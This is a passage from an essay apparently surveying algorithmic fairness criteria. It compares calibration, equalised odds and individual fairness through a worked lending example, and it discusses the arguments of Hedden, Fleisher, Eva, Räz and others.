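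The rooms also differ from races or sexes, because being in room A has no history and doesn't affect which coin a person gets. Hedden accepts this and points out that one fair predictor with unequal error rates is enough to show that equal rates are not a general requirement. That is correct, but the coins example doesn't rule out that fairness requires equal error rates between groups when one of them has suffered injustice.

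### One threshold, different error rates

The error rates differ because room A has more clear cases. Predicting tails is wrong 12.5% of the time for a coin with a 12.5% chance of heads, but 40% of the time for a coin with a 40% chance. More generally, a group's error rates depend on both the threshold and how its members' risks are spread out.

Error rates count people far from the decision threshold as well as marginal cases, the people close to it. This is called the problem of infra-marginality. Ayres described it in 2002, and Corbett-Davies and Goel later applied it to algorithms. They compare marginal cases instead. By this standard, the least promising applicant a lender approves should be equally promising in each group.

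The running example shows how much the spread matters. Suppose the lender obtains rent records that identify 300 of the group B applicants it refused, 240 of whom would repay. Their score rises to 0.8, and the score of the other 2,860 refused applicants falls to 0.084. The scores are still calibrated and the threshold is still 0.75, but group B's true positive rate rises from 60% to 80%, the same as group A's, and its false positive rate rises from 4.3% to 6.4%. These rates changed only because the lender knows more about the applicants, who are no more likely to repay than before.

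The same example shows a weakness in relying on calibration and a single threshold. A lender that already had the rent records could leave them out of its scoring. Its scores would be calibrated and its threshold the same for everyone, yet it would turn away 240 good borrowers it could have identified. Fleisher describes a case of Eva's in which a bank does something similar on purpose by scoring people only by zip code. Black and white applicants from the same area default at similar rates, so the score is calibrated, but the bank chose it because Black applicants live mainly in areas with low scores.

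Hedden doesn't claim that calibration is enough for fairness, and suggests that a fair predictor may also have to ignore group membership and proxies for it. In the lending example, though, comparing true positive rates would have given a reason to look into the missing rent records.

### The costs of error

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Long argues that fairness requires a decision-maker to give the risk and harm of errors equal weight for each group. If a default harms the lender equally whoever the borrower is, the lender should apply its 75% threshold to everyone. Each group's error rates will then depend on how risk is distributed within it.

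Making the rates equal can mean treating the same mistake as more costly in one group than in another. The correction in the previous section withdraws loans from some applicants in group A who have an 85.7% chance of repaying. This would make financial sense only if a default cost at least six times what a repaid loan earns. It also grants loans to some applicants in group B who have a 15.2% chance of repaying, which would make financial sense only if a default cost less than a fifth of what a repaid loan earns.

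People harmed by equalising error rates may also have a complaint. Fleisher discusses Castro's example of a court that uses a predictor to identify defendants likely to commit violent crimes, who are more often men. To equalise false positive rates, the designers set a lower threshold for labelling women as high risk. Some women then receive the label only because more men are violent. Long and others give cases in which equalising false positive rates makes predictions less accurate for the group it was meant to protect.

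Long's principle can require a different threshold for each group. Excessive bail, for example, may do more harm to members of a disadvantaged group. Refusing a loan could likewise do more harm to people in group B if they had nowhere else to borrow. But the right adjustment to the thresholds would depend on how much harm a refusal does, and there is no reason to expect that adjustment to make the error rates equal.

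### When one group is harder to judge

Every coin in Hedden's example has an accurate label, but loan applicants do not, and the evidence about them may be worse in one group than in another. Grant defends equalised odds on the basis of this difference.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Someone who would repay a loan but lives in a poor area may be unable to show that they are a better risk than their neighbours. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". The 480 good borrowers in group B whom the lender refused may be in this position, since they have the same score as 2,680 people who would default.

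Grant also revises equalised odds in a way that avoids Hedden's counterexample. The revised condition sorts people by whether they were qualified when the decision was made, rather than by what they later do, as the usual version does. Whether someone was qualified may depend on their objective chance of the outcome. For a loan, this could mean having a high enough chance of repaying. The condition then compares how often the decision-maker classifies qualified people correctly in each group, and does the same for unqualified people.

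Suppose "qualified" in the coins example means having a coin that is more likely than not to land heads. The predictor then classifies everyone in both rooms correctly. Three people in room A with 75% coins get tails through bad luck, but the predictions about them are still correct. Hedden's third premise is therefore false for the revised condition, but still true for the ordinary one.

The revised condition is much harder to check because nobody can observe an applicant's objective chance of repaying. Some good risks default and some bad risks repay, so even a complete record of outcomes, like the lender's table, can't show whether the condition holds. The revised condition can also conflict with calibration. If group membership carries information about risk that no other available evidence captures, a lender may have to use group membership to keep the scores calibrated.

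Long and Grant disagree about what a decision-maker owes to people who are hard to judge. On Long's view, a lender that weighs the costs equally and uses the evidence it has may have treated everyone fairly. On Grant's view, good borrowers in group B can still complain that the lender is less likely to recognise them as good borrowers. We can't use Hedden's example to settle this disagreement because, with the labels, nobody in it is hard to judge.

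Lazar and Stone offer a more practical test, under which a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably compromising its predictions for advantaged groups. Using such a model can reinforce past injustice, especially if that injustice caused the poor performance. The result depends on how accuracy is measured. The lender classifies 85% of group B correctly and only 80% of group A, so the model is not less accurate for group B overall. But if accuracy is measured only among good borrowers, the rent records are a clear improvement, because they help group B without making group A worse off. The lottery is harder to defend, because it takes loans away from 360 good borrowers in group A.

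### Caring equally about mistakes

Other defenders of error rates compare the two kinds of error within each group. In group A, the lender approves 320 defaulters and refuses 480 good borrowers, a ratio of two to three. In group B, it approves 120 defaulters and refuses 480 good borrowers, a ratio of one to four. The lender might therefore seem more concerned about defaults in group B and less concerned about refusing people who would repay.

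Babic and Johnson King (2025) argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which further facts could explain away.

The legal scholar Hellman reaches a similar conclusion. Deciding how many dangerous people to release to avoid jailing one harmless person is a moral judgement, and a court should make the same judgement for Black and white defendants. If the ratio differs between the two groups, the court may have applied different standards. But Hellman considers the difference only suggestive evidence of this, because the ratio also depends on the base rate. The lender's ratios, for example, differ even though a single threshold, applied to calibrated scores, could have produced all its decisions.

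### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Hedden defends calibration on the grounds that a score should have the same value as evidence whichever group a person belongs to. Hu (2025) objects that a score can meet this standard only for the groups someone has chosen to check. Suppose the 840 applicants the lender approves in group B are half renters and half homeowners. If 390 of the renters and 330 of the homeowners would repay, the score of 0.857 is right for group B as a whole, but the repayment rate is 93% for renters and 79% for homeowners.

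Nielsen and Stewart prove that a score can be calibrated for every way of dividing a population only if it predicts perfectly, so Hu's objection applies to any realistic predictor. Eva answers that we are likely to care only about socially significant groups, such as those defined by race or sex. That is reasonable, but moral and social judgements then decide which groups count. The answer also doesn't favour equal error rates, since they too can hold between two races and fail between renters and homeowners.

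The claim that fairness requires calibration also faces apparent counterexamples. Fleisher imagines a city that must decide which homes need treatment for lead paint. Missing a contaminated home could poison a child, while treatment is cheap, so the city's system gives every home the maximum score. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score indicates a higher risk for them than for white homeowners. The scores aren't calibrated, but nobody has been treated unfairly. The example is convincing but unusual, because everybody gets the benefit and the score doesn't distinguish between homeowners.

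Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* gives a more ordinary example. In a job market where past sexism has left men more likely to be qualified for certain posts, judging an applicant to be qualified means something different for men and women. People do not usually think this alone makes the hiring process unfair.

### Reading a gap as a warning

Hedden's argument succeeds against the ordinary version of equalised odds. The coin predictor is fair and its error rates differ, so equal error rates can't be part of the definition of fairness. Many of the replies are compatible with this conclusion. Hellman, and Babic and Johnson King, treat unequal errors only as evidence of unfairness, and Hedden accepts that they may be some evidence. Grant defends a different requirement, which the coin predictor meets. The objections of Hu, Fleisher and Lippert-Rasmussen count more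 against the claim that calibration is the one statistical condition fairness requires.

Equal error rates do not prove fairness either. Fleisher describes a college that accurately predicts which white applicants will graduate but chooses Black applicants at random. Its false positive rates for the two groups could still be equal by luck.

Fleisher concludes that all these criteria are best used as evidence, and compares them to fingerprints on a murder weapon. Fingerprints matter to an investigation even though the murderer may have worn gloves, or the weapon may have been stolen from an innocent person whose prints are still on it. How strongly a gap in error rates suggests bias depends partly on how likely the gap would be if the system were fair. When base rates differ and scores are calibrated, some gap is almost certain, so finding one is only weak evidence that the predictor is biased.

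In the case of COMPAS, Fleisher nevertheless considers the gap in false positive rates stronger evidence than the tool's calibration, because people wrongly classified as high-risk face unnecessary detention. Fleisher also argues that the difference in rearrest rates results from injustices such as unequal economic opportunities or biased policing. This is a good reason to think the wider system is unfair, but it gives less support to ProPublica's charge against the tool, since an unbiased predictor using the same arrest records would also have unequal error rates. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people. Narayanan would instead examine the organisations that use the algorithms.

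The gap in the lender's true positive rates is more informative than the gap in its false positive rates. With equal precision and different base rates, the false positive rates would differ even if the lender approved the same share of good borrowers in each group. But those conditions don't require the true positive rates to be 80% and 60%. That gap could still have an innocent explanation, since good borrowers often have lower scores in a group where fewer people repay. The lender might also have applied a stricter standard to group B, or ignored information that would have helped group B's good borrowers.

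An investigator could test these explanations by checking the thresholds, the calibration of the scores and the information the lender left out. If the lender already has the rent records, it can close the gap in true positive rates by using them. If no available information would identify more of the good borrowers in group B, the lender may have judged everyone as well as it could. Group B's lower repayment rate and poorer evidence would still need explaining, but their causes may lie outside the lender's control.

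## Individual fairness: treating similar people similarly

The lender could match group A's approval rate of 56% by approving 2,240 applicants from group B at random, while still vetting group A carefully. On average, 672 of those borrowers would repay. That is fewer than the 720 good borrowers it approves in group B now, even though it would be lending to more than twice as many people in that group. Demographic parity would hold, but the lender could reject a group B applicant with an excellent file and approve one with a terrible file.

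Dwork, Hardt and colleagues proposed individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), partly in response to cases like this. They point out that a firm may choose randomly through carelessness, or deliberately pick unqualified members of a group so that their failures seem to justify later discrimination. Moritz Hardt later co-wrote the paper that named equalised odds.

Equalised odds prevents part of this abuse. Careful vetting favours good borrowers over defaulters, while a lottery gives both the same chance. A lender that vets one group and draws lots in the other therefore cannot equalise both error rates. If vetting approves 80% of good borrowers in group A, the lender could still satisfy equal opportunity by approving a random 80% of group B. But even equalised odds constrains only the share of good borrowers approved in each group, not which ones.

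### The similarity condition

Dwork and colleagues require the following for every pair of people:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

- x and y are the two people.
- M is the decision rule. Mx is the set of chances it gives x, such as a 90% chance of a loan and a 10% chance of a refusal.
- D measures how far apart the two people's chances are.
- d is the similarity metric, which is zero for people who are alike for the task and larger for people who are less alike.

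The difference in treatment may therefore be no larger than the difference between the people. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition.

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants went to the same school and have similar grades and test scores, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The college considers wealth irrelevant, so the metric leaves it out and puts the applicants only 0.01 apart. A predictor trained on past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. The condition fails because the chances differ by 0.2, which is more than 0.01. If the wealthier applicant's chance stayed at 0.9, the other's would have to be at least 0.89.

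For a yes-or-no decision, this example and those below measure D as the difference between two people's chances of a yes. Dwork and colleagues also offer a ratio measure, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's chances of any outcome. The choice matters for rare outcomes. If one defendant has a 2% chance of detention and another has a 1% chance, the difference is 0.01, but the ratio measure is 0.69 because one chance is double the other.

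The condition rules out most sharp cut-offs. With a threshold of 0.75, an applicant who scores 0.76 is certain to get a loan and one who scores 0.74 is certain to be refused, so the metric would have to put them a distance of 1 apart. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, note that if people's features vary continuously, a rule that gives everyone a definite yes or no can satisfy the condition only by giving everyone the same answer. A decision-maker can avoid this by letting the chance of a yes rise gradually with the score and drawing lots. Not everyone thinks this is better than a cut-off. Fleisher cites an objection by Johnson and Jordan that a similar principle in law would forbid a minimum driving age.

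### The most profitable fair policy

Many decision rules satisfy the condition for any given metric, including every rule that treats everybody identically. Dwork and colleagues let the decision-maker choose among them by minimising its expected loss. For a lender, the unknowns are each applicant's chance of a loan, and the expected loss is a weighted sum of these chances. For each pair of applicants, the two chances may differ by at most d(x, y). The expected loss and the constraints are all linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, like the one for equalised odds. It can be very large, because the lender's 8,000 applicants form almost 32 million pairs.

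The running example can be solved by hand. Suppose the metric is the difference between two applicants' credit scores, which Dwork and colleagues mention as a metric already in use. The lender's scores take three values: 0.857 for the 3,080 approved applicants, 0.273 for those refused in group A, and 0.152 for those refused in group B. Applicants with the same score are at distance zero and must have the same chance of approval, so there are three unknowns, one for each score.

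The strong applicants' chance of a loan may exceed that of the refused applicants in group A by at most 58.4 percentage points, because their scores differ by 0.584. Within that limit, each extra point for the strong applicants earns the lender 13.2. Beyond it, the lender would also have to raise the chance of the refused applicants in group A, at a cost of 33.6 per point. The most profitable fair policy therefore gives each strong applicant a 58.4% chance of a loan and everyone else no chance. Profit falls from 1,320 to 771, and nobody the lender originally refused benefits.

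The result depends on the metric. If the metric put every creditworthy applicant at distance 1 from every applicant who is not creditworthy, the lender's original decisions would satisfy individual fairness unchanged.

### Merit, counterfactuals and individual justice

Merit-based fairness, which Joseph and co-authors introduced in 2016, is one of several other standards for treating individuals fairly. It forbids favouring a less qualified person over a more qualified one. If the credit score measures merit, the lender's sharp threshold meets this standard but fails the similarity condition. Fleisher objects that oppression affects who acquires merit, so a rule that rewards merit is likely to reproduce existing bias.

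Another approach compares each person with an imaginary counterpart. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a version in which the counterpart differs only in a sensitive attribute such as race, and the two predictions must be equal or close. A lender that scores people by postcode could pass this test, since changing the recorded race would leave the postcode the same. Kusner and co-authors' fuller definition of counterfactual fairness (2017) uses a causal model to work out how the person's other features would have differed too. Fleisher notes that requiring the same result whatever a person's race rules out policies that take race into account to correct an injustice, whereas the similarity condition can allow them.

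Individualised justice is more demanding, because it requires judging each person on their own case, without generalising from other people. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that an individually fair predictor violates this principle, because it treats everyone with the same recorded features alike, based on how earlier people with those features behaved. In this respect, individual fairness resembles a group measure with very small groups.

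Räz (2022), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, disagrees. If the recorded features are detailed enough to identify each person, such as a complete DNA sequence, and the metric puts every two people at distance 1, the condition permits a separate judgement about each person. That is true, but every possible decision rule then satisfies the condition, including arbitrary ones. Räz has shown that the condition is compatible with individualised justice, but the condition does nothing to bring such justice about. Binns's point still applies to any predictor that learns from other people's records.

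### Unfair decisions that pass

Fleisher denies that treating similar people similarly is enough for fairness. In one counterexample, an admissions system recommends rejecting every applicant. In another, the designers of an individually fair tool for predicting reoffending add the same large amount to everyone's risk score for no reason. Both systems satisfy the condition, because the first treats all applicants the same and the second leaves the differences between scores unchanged. The rejected applicants and the people with inflated scores could still reasonably complain of unfairness.

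A defender could say that these systems are unjust or harmful without being unfair. Fleisher replies that fairness includes being able to justify how one treats people, and that the distinction would in any case make the condition less useful, since clearly wrong decisions would pass. Another possible defence is that the linear program would not reject everyone without a reason. But the only reason it considers is the decision-maker's loss. If a default cost the lender more than six times what a repaid loan earns, even the strong applicants would be unprofitable, and the program would refuse everybody. (Universal rejection also satisfies equalised odds, with both rates at zero, so this example doesn't favour one measure over the other.)

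Räz shows that a malicious decision-maker could aim such changes at a particular group. Because the condition limits only the distances between scores, any transformation that never increases a distance preserves the condition. One could reverse the whole scale, so that the worst candidates score highest, or only part of it. Suppose an employer reverses the scores between 0.6 and 0.7 and lowers everything above them by 0.2. A candidate who scored 0.7 now scores 0.5, while one who scored 0.6 keeps that score. If most candidates in that range belong to one group, the employer will prefer that group's weaker candidates to its stronger ones, which is the abuse Dwork and colleagues wanted to prevent.

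Räz's attack works best when groups are concentrated in different parts of the scale, and group measures would detect some versions of it. Requiring scores to also preserve the order of merit would prevent the reversals, but not the across-the-board increase in risk scores.

### Choosing the metric

Dwork and colleagues say that one of the most challenging parts of their framework is justifying the assumption that a metric is available. Ideally, the metric would measure how similar people really are for the task. If no such metric is available, they suggest using the best approximation society can agree on, which a regulator might set or a civil rights organisation might propose. They also suggest keeping it public and open to revision.

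Comparing recorded features is not enough to judge whether two people are similar. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit person, who differ in obvious ways but may be alike in their risk of a stroke. Learning a similarity metric from data is also difficult. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) states that, without further context, turning ideas of similarity into a distance is an "ill-posed mathematical question".

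Several researchers have instead tried to learn the metric from people's judgements about which individuals are alike. Averaging many judgements removes random mistakes, but Fleisher worries that it keeps any bias most of the judges share, such as undervaluing the same group. Fleisher doesn't think this makes human judgement useless, since ethics has no substitute for it, but recommends checking the results against group measures that might reveal the bias.

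The metric also depends on moral judgements about which differences matter. Fleisher compares two universities whose predictors take race into account. At one, the predictor has learned to favour white applicants from the admissions committee's past decisions. Favouring them predicts success accurately because racism on campus and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation, so it treats a Black applicant with 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400. Each could construct a metric under which its own decisions treat similar people similarly. We need to know which use of race is fair before we can choose between the metrics, so Fleisher concludes that this condition can't define fairness.

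Defenders can accept this and still use the condition to enforce judgements made beforehand. For example, a college that has decided family wealth is irrelevant can use the condition to find pairs of applicants whom its predictor treats differently because of wealth. Fleisher finds this reply promising, as long as nobody presents the condition as a definition of fairness.

### Can a number capture similarity?

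Fleisher's remaining objection is that some values have no common scale. In the example, Alice is the ideal student, and an applicant's distance from her measures how far the applicant falls short. Two applicants, Bridget and Claire, have identical grades and test scores, but Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The admissions committee can't decide between them. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, and the committee reasonably remains undecided.

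1. The committee can't choose between Bridget and the original Claire, so they are equally far from Alice.
2. It can't choose between Bridget and the improved Claire either, so they are also equally far from Alice.
3. The improved Claire is clearly better than the original Claire, so she is closer to Alice.

No set of numbers makes all three statements true. Group measures avoid this problem because they require only information about which group each person belongs to.

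The argument assumes that being unable to choose between two applicants means placing them at equal distances from the ideal, which a defender of individual fairness could deny. The condition uses the metric only to limit differences in treatment, and a college could set reasonable limits without claiming that they rank every applicant's overall worth. Fleisher also considers a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked, but it would restrict treatment less because it doesn't show how large the differences are. Ben-David and colleagues describe another alternative, by Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, which needs no scale but relies on people who know the field to mark the pairs that deserve similar treatment.

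### A fair way to build the metric

Eva (2024) argues in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that building a metric by machine leads to a regress. Suppose the lender uses a second predictor to find which features are relevant to repayment, and builds the metric from those features. The second predictor may be unfair too. Testing it for individual fairness would require another metric, and building that metric would require another predictor. The lender could test the second predictor by some other standard, but Eva asks why individual fairness, if it is a requirement of fairness, would not apply to that predictor as well. If the lender doesn't test the second predictor at all, it is assuming that its metric is fair.

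Eva adds that equally accurate predictors often rely on different features. One might predict repayment from income and another from past debts. Two applicants with the same income but different debts would be close together on an income-based metric and far apart on a debt-based one, and we couldn't choose between the metrics on accuracy. Dwork and colleagues suggest letting people help choose the metric used to judge them, but Eva replies that someone who is too optimistic about racism might choose a metric that hides it.

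The regress ends if people choose the metric openly on moral grounds instead of deriving it from a predictor. They then face Fleisher's problems of bias and prior moral judgement, which are serious but familiar from other public decisions. Even when people disagree about the metric, they can sometimes identify unfairness. If two applicants are similar on every seriously proposed metric and the lender treats them very differently, that is good evidence of unfairness.

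### Would group measures catch the same abuses?

Eva proposes replacing the similarity condition with a weaker form of base rate tracking, which requires only that the gap between two groups' average scores not exceed the gap between their base rates. This criterion does not require a measure of similarity between individuals. Eva argues that, together with other group measures, it detects the abuses on Dwork and colleagues' list at least as well as individual fairness does.

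Four of the six abuses penalise people for belonging to a group, either openly or through a stand-in such as neighbourhood. Base rate tracking alone can miss these. Suppose the lender looked only at group membership and gave everyone in group A a score of 0.6 and everyone in group B 0.3. This is blatant discrimination, but the gap in average scores matches the gap in base rates, and the scores are even calibrated. Individual fairness would detect the discrimination if its metric treated applicants with the same finances as alike. Equalised odds would also detect it, because a threshold between the two scores would approve everyone in group A and nobody in group B. Eva's claim therefore holds here, but only if the other group measures are used alongside base rate tracking.

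The other two abuses are choosing the wrong members of a group and "reverse tokenism", in which a bank rejects one outstanding applicant from outside a group to rebut complaints that it discriminates against that group. Eva concedes that swapping the scores of a strong and a weak applicant in the same group leaves the average unchanged, but argues that many such swaps would show up in error rates or calibration. The lender's figures support this. If it swapped the scores of 100 strong and 100 weak applicants in group B, the group's precision would fall from 85.7% to about 77%, and its true positive rate from 60% to about 54%. A single swap would lower precision by less than 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

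Group measures can miss some abuses even when they are widespread. Suppose the lender can fund only half of its 840 strong applicants in group B, and it chooses those who know its staff. If personal connections are unrelated to repayment, the approval rate, error rates and precision will on average be the same as if it had drawn lots. The similarity condition distinguishes the two policies, because a lottery gives every strong applicant a 50% chance of approval, while favouritism guarantees approval for some and rules it out for the rest. A group measure would reveal the favouritism only if somebody thought to compare applicants with and without connections.

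Eva also argues that a single exchange of scores is not an injustice to the group. That may be right, but the person who loses a loan because of it still has a complaint, and individual fairness was meant to protect that person.

### Grading imperfect decisions

The similarity condition either holds or fails, and a single pair of applicants is enough to violate it. To evaluate a fairness correction, an analyst therefore needs to measure how badly the decisions violate the condition before and after the correction. Unlike error rates, this measure requires no record of outcomes, so the lender can compare how it treats any two applicants, including those it refused, before anyone has repaid or defaulted.

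The simplest scores count pairs of people. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) describes one that counts how many pairs of similar people receive the same classification. An analyst can also count the pairs that violate the condition. The maximum-sensitivity score in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025) instead reports the worst case.

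Zemel and co-authors introduced a third kind of score, called consistency, in 2013. It is based on the gap between each person's decision (1 or 0) and the average decision for the k most similar people, known as nearest neighbours. Consistency is 1 minus the average gap, so 100% means everybody received the same decision as their neighbours.

The table compares five policies for the lender, again using the difference in credit scores as the metric. "Strong" applicants are the 3,080 who score 0.857, and no policy gives a loan to anyone else. The first two columns of figures compare people's chances of getting a loan. A violation is the amount by which the difference between two people's chances exceeds the distance between them. Consistency compares actual decisions, so its figures for lotteries are averages.

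| Policy | Pairs violated | Largest violation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all strong applicants | 47.4% | 0.416 | 100% |
| Give each a 60% chance | 16.9% | 0.016 | 82% |
| Give each a 58.4% chance | 0% | 0 | 81% |
| Give each a 58.4% chance, but refuse one outright | 0.01% | 0.584 | 81% |
| Refuse everyone | 0% | 0 | 100% |

If we count the pairs of applicants whose treatment violates individual fairness, the 60% lottery scores much worse than refusing one strong applicant outright, even though the lottery's violations are tiny. Measuring the largest violation instead reverses that ranking, but the score is the same whether the lender singles out one strong applicant or a hundred. Rejecting everyone gets a perfect score on both measures.

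Consistency gives the original policy a perfect score as well, because each applicant's nearest neighbours have the same credit score and receive the same decision. It doesn't compare strong applicants with refused ones, and all the violations are between these two groups. Consistency can miss redlining for a similar reason. If the metric includes address, an applicant in a redlined district will have nearest neighbours whom the lender also refused. Consistency also penalises the 58.4% lottery, which satisfies the condition exactly, because neighbours draw different lots.

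Comparing each of the lender's applicants with only ten near neighbours reduces the number of comparisons from almost 32 million to 80,000. *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* approximates its other scores in the same way. But approximating the largest violation this way would also miss the violations in the original policy.

Averages hide people like the strong applicant whom the lender refuses outright. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) builds on work by Waller and co-authors that reports each person's gap separately, and gives more weight to neighbours who are more alike. If the analyst used chances instead of actual decisions, that applicant's gap would be about 0.584, while most other people's would be zero. These gaps identify who may have been treated unfairly, but they still depend on the metric. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual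 and group fairness* (2026), for example, uses straight-line distance between people's features "for simplicity", but acknowledges that choosing a metric usually requires deep knowledge of the subject.

### Evidence of mistreatment

Ben-David and colleagues have a more general way to compare decision rules that are all imperfectly fair, which starts from what an individual could show as proof. They define an evidence set as a small group of people whose treatment proves unfairness, however everyone else was treated. Two people are enough for the similarity condition, but equalised odds has no evidence sets, because no fixed handful of cases can prove that two groups' overall rates differ.

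They also require a fairness measure to identify who in the evidence set is mistreated. The original similarity condition doesn't do this, because it treats the person with the better chance and the one with the worse chance symmetrically. Once people agree that a loan is better than a refusal, the mistreated person is the one with the lower chance of a loan. An analyst can then calculate the share of people mistreated, the probability that a random sample contains evidence of unfairness, or the "edit distance", which is the smallest share of decisions that must change to make the rule fair.

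These scores can disagree sharply. Ben-David and colleagues imagine a group of people who are all alike, only one of whom gets a benefit. In a group of 100, 99 people are mistreated, but changing one decision makes the rule fair by taking the benefit away from the person who had it, without helping anyone else.

The same thing happens with the lender. Under its original policy, each of the 4,920 refused applicants is less than 1 away from an approved applicant, so 61.5% of applicants count as mistreated. The share is 44% in group A and 79% in group B, which are the groups' refusal rates, because every refused applicant counts as mistreated under this metric. If every decision must be a definite yes or no, the lender can satisfy the condition only by treating everybody alike, and the way to do so that reverses the fewest decisions is to cancel all 3,080 approvals. A small edit distance therefore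 doesn't mean that a correction would benefit the people who were mistreated.

Ben-David and colleagues also offer a way to compare rules without giving each a single score. One rule is better than another if all the evidence against the first is also evidence against the second. By this standard, the 60% lottery is better than the lender's original policy, since the original policy also violates every pair that the lottery violates. But the lottery can't be ranked against the policy that refuses one strong applicant outright, because the two violate different pairs. Refusing everyone again comes out best, since there is no evidence against it.

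Scores for a single decision can also miss unfairness that arises over several stages. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, describe a company that hires people into teams and later promotes the best performer on each team. Similar candidates may have similar chances of being hired, and the company may compare the members of each team fairly. But if it almost always puts minority candidates on teams with a more qualified colleague from the majority, they will be much less likely to be promoted than similar candidates on other teams. An auditor who examined hiring and promotion separately could find both stages individually fair.

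## Where equalised odds and individual fairness conflict

The lender can satisfy equalised odds with the lottery described earlier, which keeps each approval in group A with probability 0.8125 and reverses each refusal in group B with probability 0.125. This correction can make the lender's decisions worse, better or neither in terms of individual fairness, depending on the similarity metric.

### One correction, conflicting results

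Suppose two applicants count as identical if the lender originally made the same prediction about them. Before the correction, identical applicants have the same chance of a loan because the prediction alone decides who gets one. Afterwards, applicants who were originally approved have an 81.25% chance in group A and a 100% chance in group B. Those who were originally refused have no chance in group A and a 12.5% chance in group B. The largest difference between identical applicants has therefore risen from 0 to 18.75 percentage points.

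An analyst might instead count applicants as identical if they have the same true outcome, since equalised odds also sorts people by outcome. On this metric, the largest violation is 1 both before and after the correction. A good borrower in group B whom the lender originally approved is still certain to get a loan, while a good borrower in group A whom it originally refused still has no chance. The correction equalises only the average chance, which is now 65% for good borrowers in each group.

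If the metric is instead the difference in credit scores, as in the previous section, the largest violation stays at 0.416, but the average violation over all pairs of applicants falls by more than half. The lender's original cut-off made some applicants' chances differ by more than their scores, and the lottery narrows some of those gaps. For example, the scores of group A's strong applicants and group B's refused applicants differ by 0.705. The lottery reduces the difference in their chances from 1 to 0.6875, which the condition allows.

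| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates | 20 points | 0 |
| Largest violation, if the same prediction makes people identical | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Largest violation, if the same outcome makes people identical | 1 | 1 |
| Largest violation, using credit scores | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| Average violation, using credit scores | 0.160 | 0.073 |

Under the same-prediction metric, no useful correction satisfies both equalised odds and individual fairness. Suppose everyone the lender originally approved now gets a loan with probability u, and everyone it refused gets one with probability v. The true positive rate is then 0.8u + 0.2v in group A and 0.6u + 0.4v in group B. These rates are equal only if u equals v, so the lender would have to ignore the prediction and give all 8,000 applicants the same chance. At this lender's costs, the best such policy is to lend to nobody.

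Better information can reduce the conflict. If the lender used the rent records described earlier, it could treat everyone with the same score alike and still close the gap in true positive rates, though not the gap in false positive rates.

### Smoothing the lottery

Lotteries can also treat similar members of the same group very differently. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) applied Hardt and colleagues' two-threshold method to the 2003 credit scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100. White applicants with scores below 25 get no loan, those with 50 or more always get one, and those in between have a 50% chance. An applicant with 24.5 therefore has no chance of a loan, while one with 25 has a 50% chance, although the first is only 1.03 times more likely to default. The applicant with 25 also has the same chance as one with 49.5, despite being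 6.6 times more likely to default.

The lottery also offers different chances to different groups. Black applicants with scores between 23.5 and 85 have a 97.2% chance of a loan, a chance no white applicant has at any score, and no Black applicant has a 50% chance. Small and colleagues consider this another kind of unfairness and propose a condition called equalised individual odds. It requires any chance open to someone in one group to be open, at some score, in every other group.

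They solve this by replacing the flat lottery with a curve that rises from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. For any pair of thresholds, the curve has the same average height as the flat lottery. They then search for new thresholds and a new average height that satisfy equalised odds. They try straight lines and three smoother shapes. With straight lines, a white applicant's chance is about 19% at scores of 24.5 and 25, and 89% at a score of 49.5.

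This barely reduced accuracy. On the credit data, the most accurate threshold for each group left an equalised-odds gap of 0.28. The flat lottery and all the curves reduced the gap to less than 0.0002, and their accuracy differed by less than 0.02 percentage points in any group. The second test used COMPAS scores for four groups defined by race and sex. The flat lottery gave white men with scores from 24 to 41 the same 11.6% chance of a high-risk label, although those at the top of this range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom. The curves removed this flaw and kept accuracy within 0.03 percentage points of the flat lottery's. Their equalised-odds gap was below 0.0003, compared with 0.148 for the most accurate thresholds.

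The curves are continuous but can still be steep. In one part of the straight-line version, one extra point of credit score raises a Black applicant's chance by 22 percentage points. Hispanic applicants keep a single threshold of 30 instead of a curve, because their scores are the least informative at the chosen error rates. Their chance jumps from 0 to 100% at that threshold, so equalised individual odds fails between them and the other groups.

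A more basic limitation is that the study checks individual fairness only within groups. Small and colleagues assume that two people of different races are too different to count as similar, because different thresholds apply to them. Their published thresholds show what this leaves out:

| Chance of a loan at a score of 30 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat lottery | 50% | 97.2% | 100% | 0% |
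| Straight-line curves | 26% | 88% | 100% | 0% |

Repayment rates at a given score also vary by race in these data, so people with the same score aren't necessarily equally good risks. But anyone who considers them similar will find large violations of individual fairness under both methods. The curves improve individual fairness within most groups, but the conflict between groups disappears only because the metric excludes it.

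### What the compatibility theorems cover

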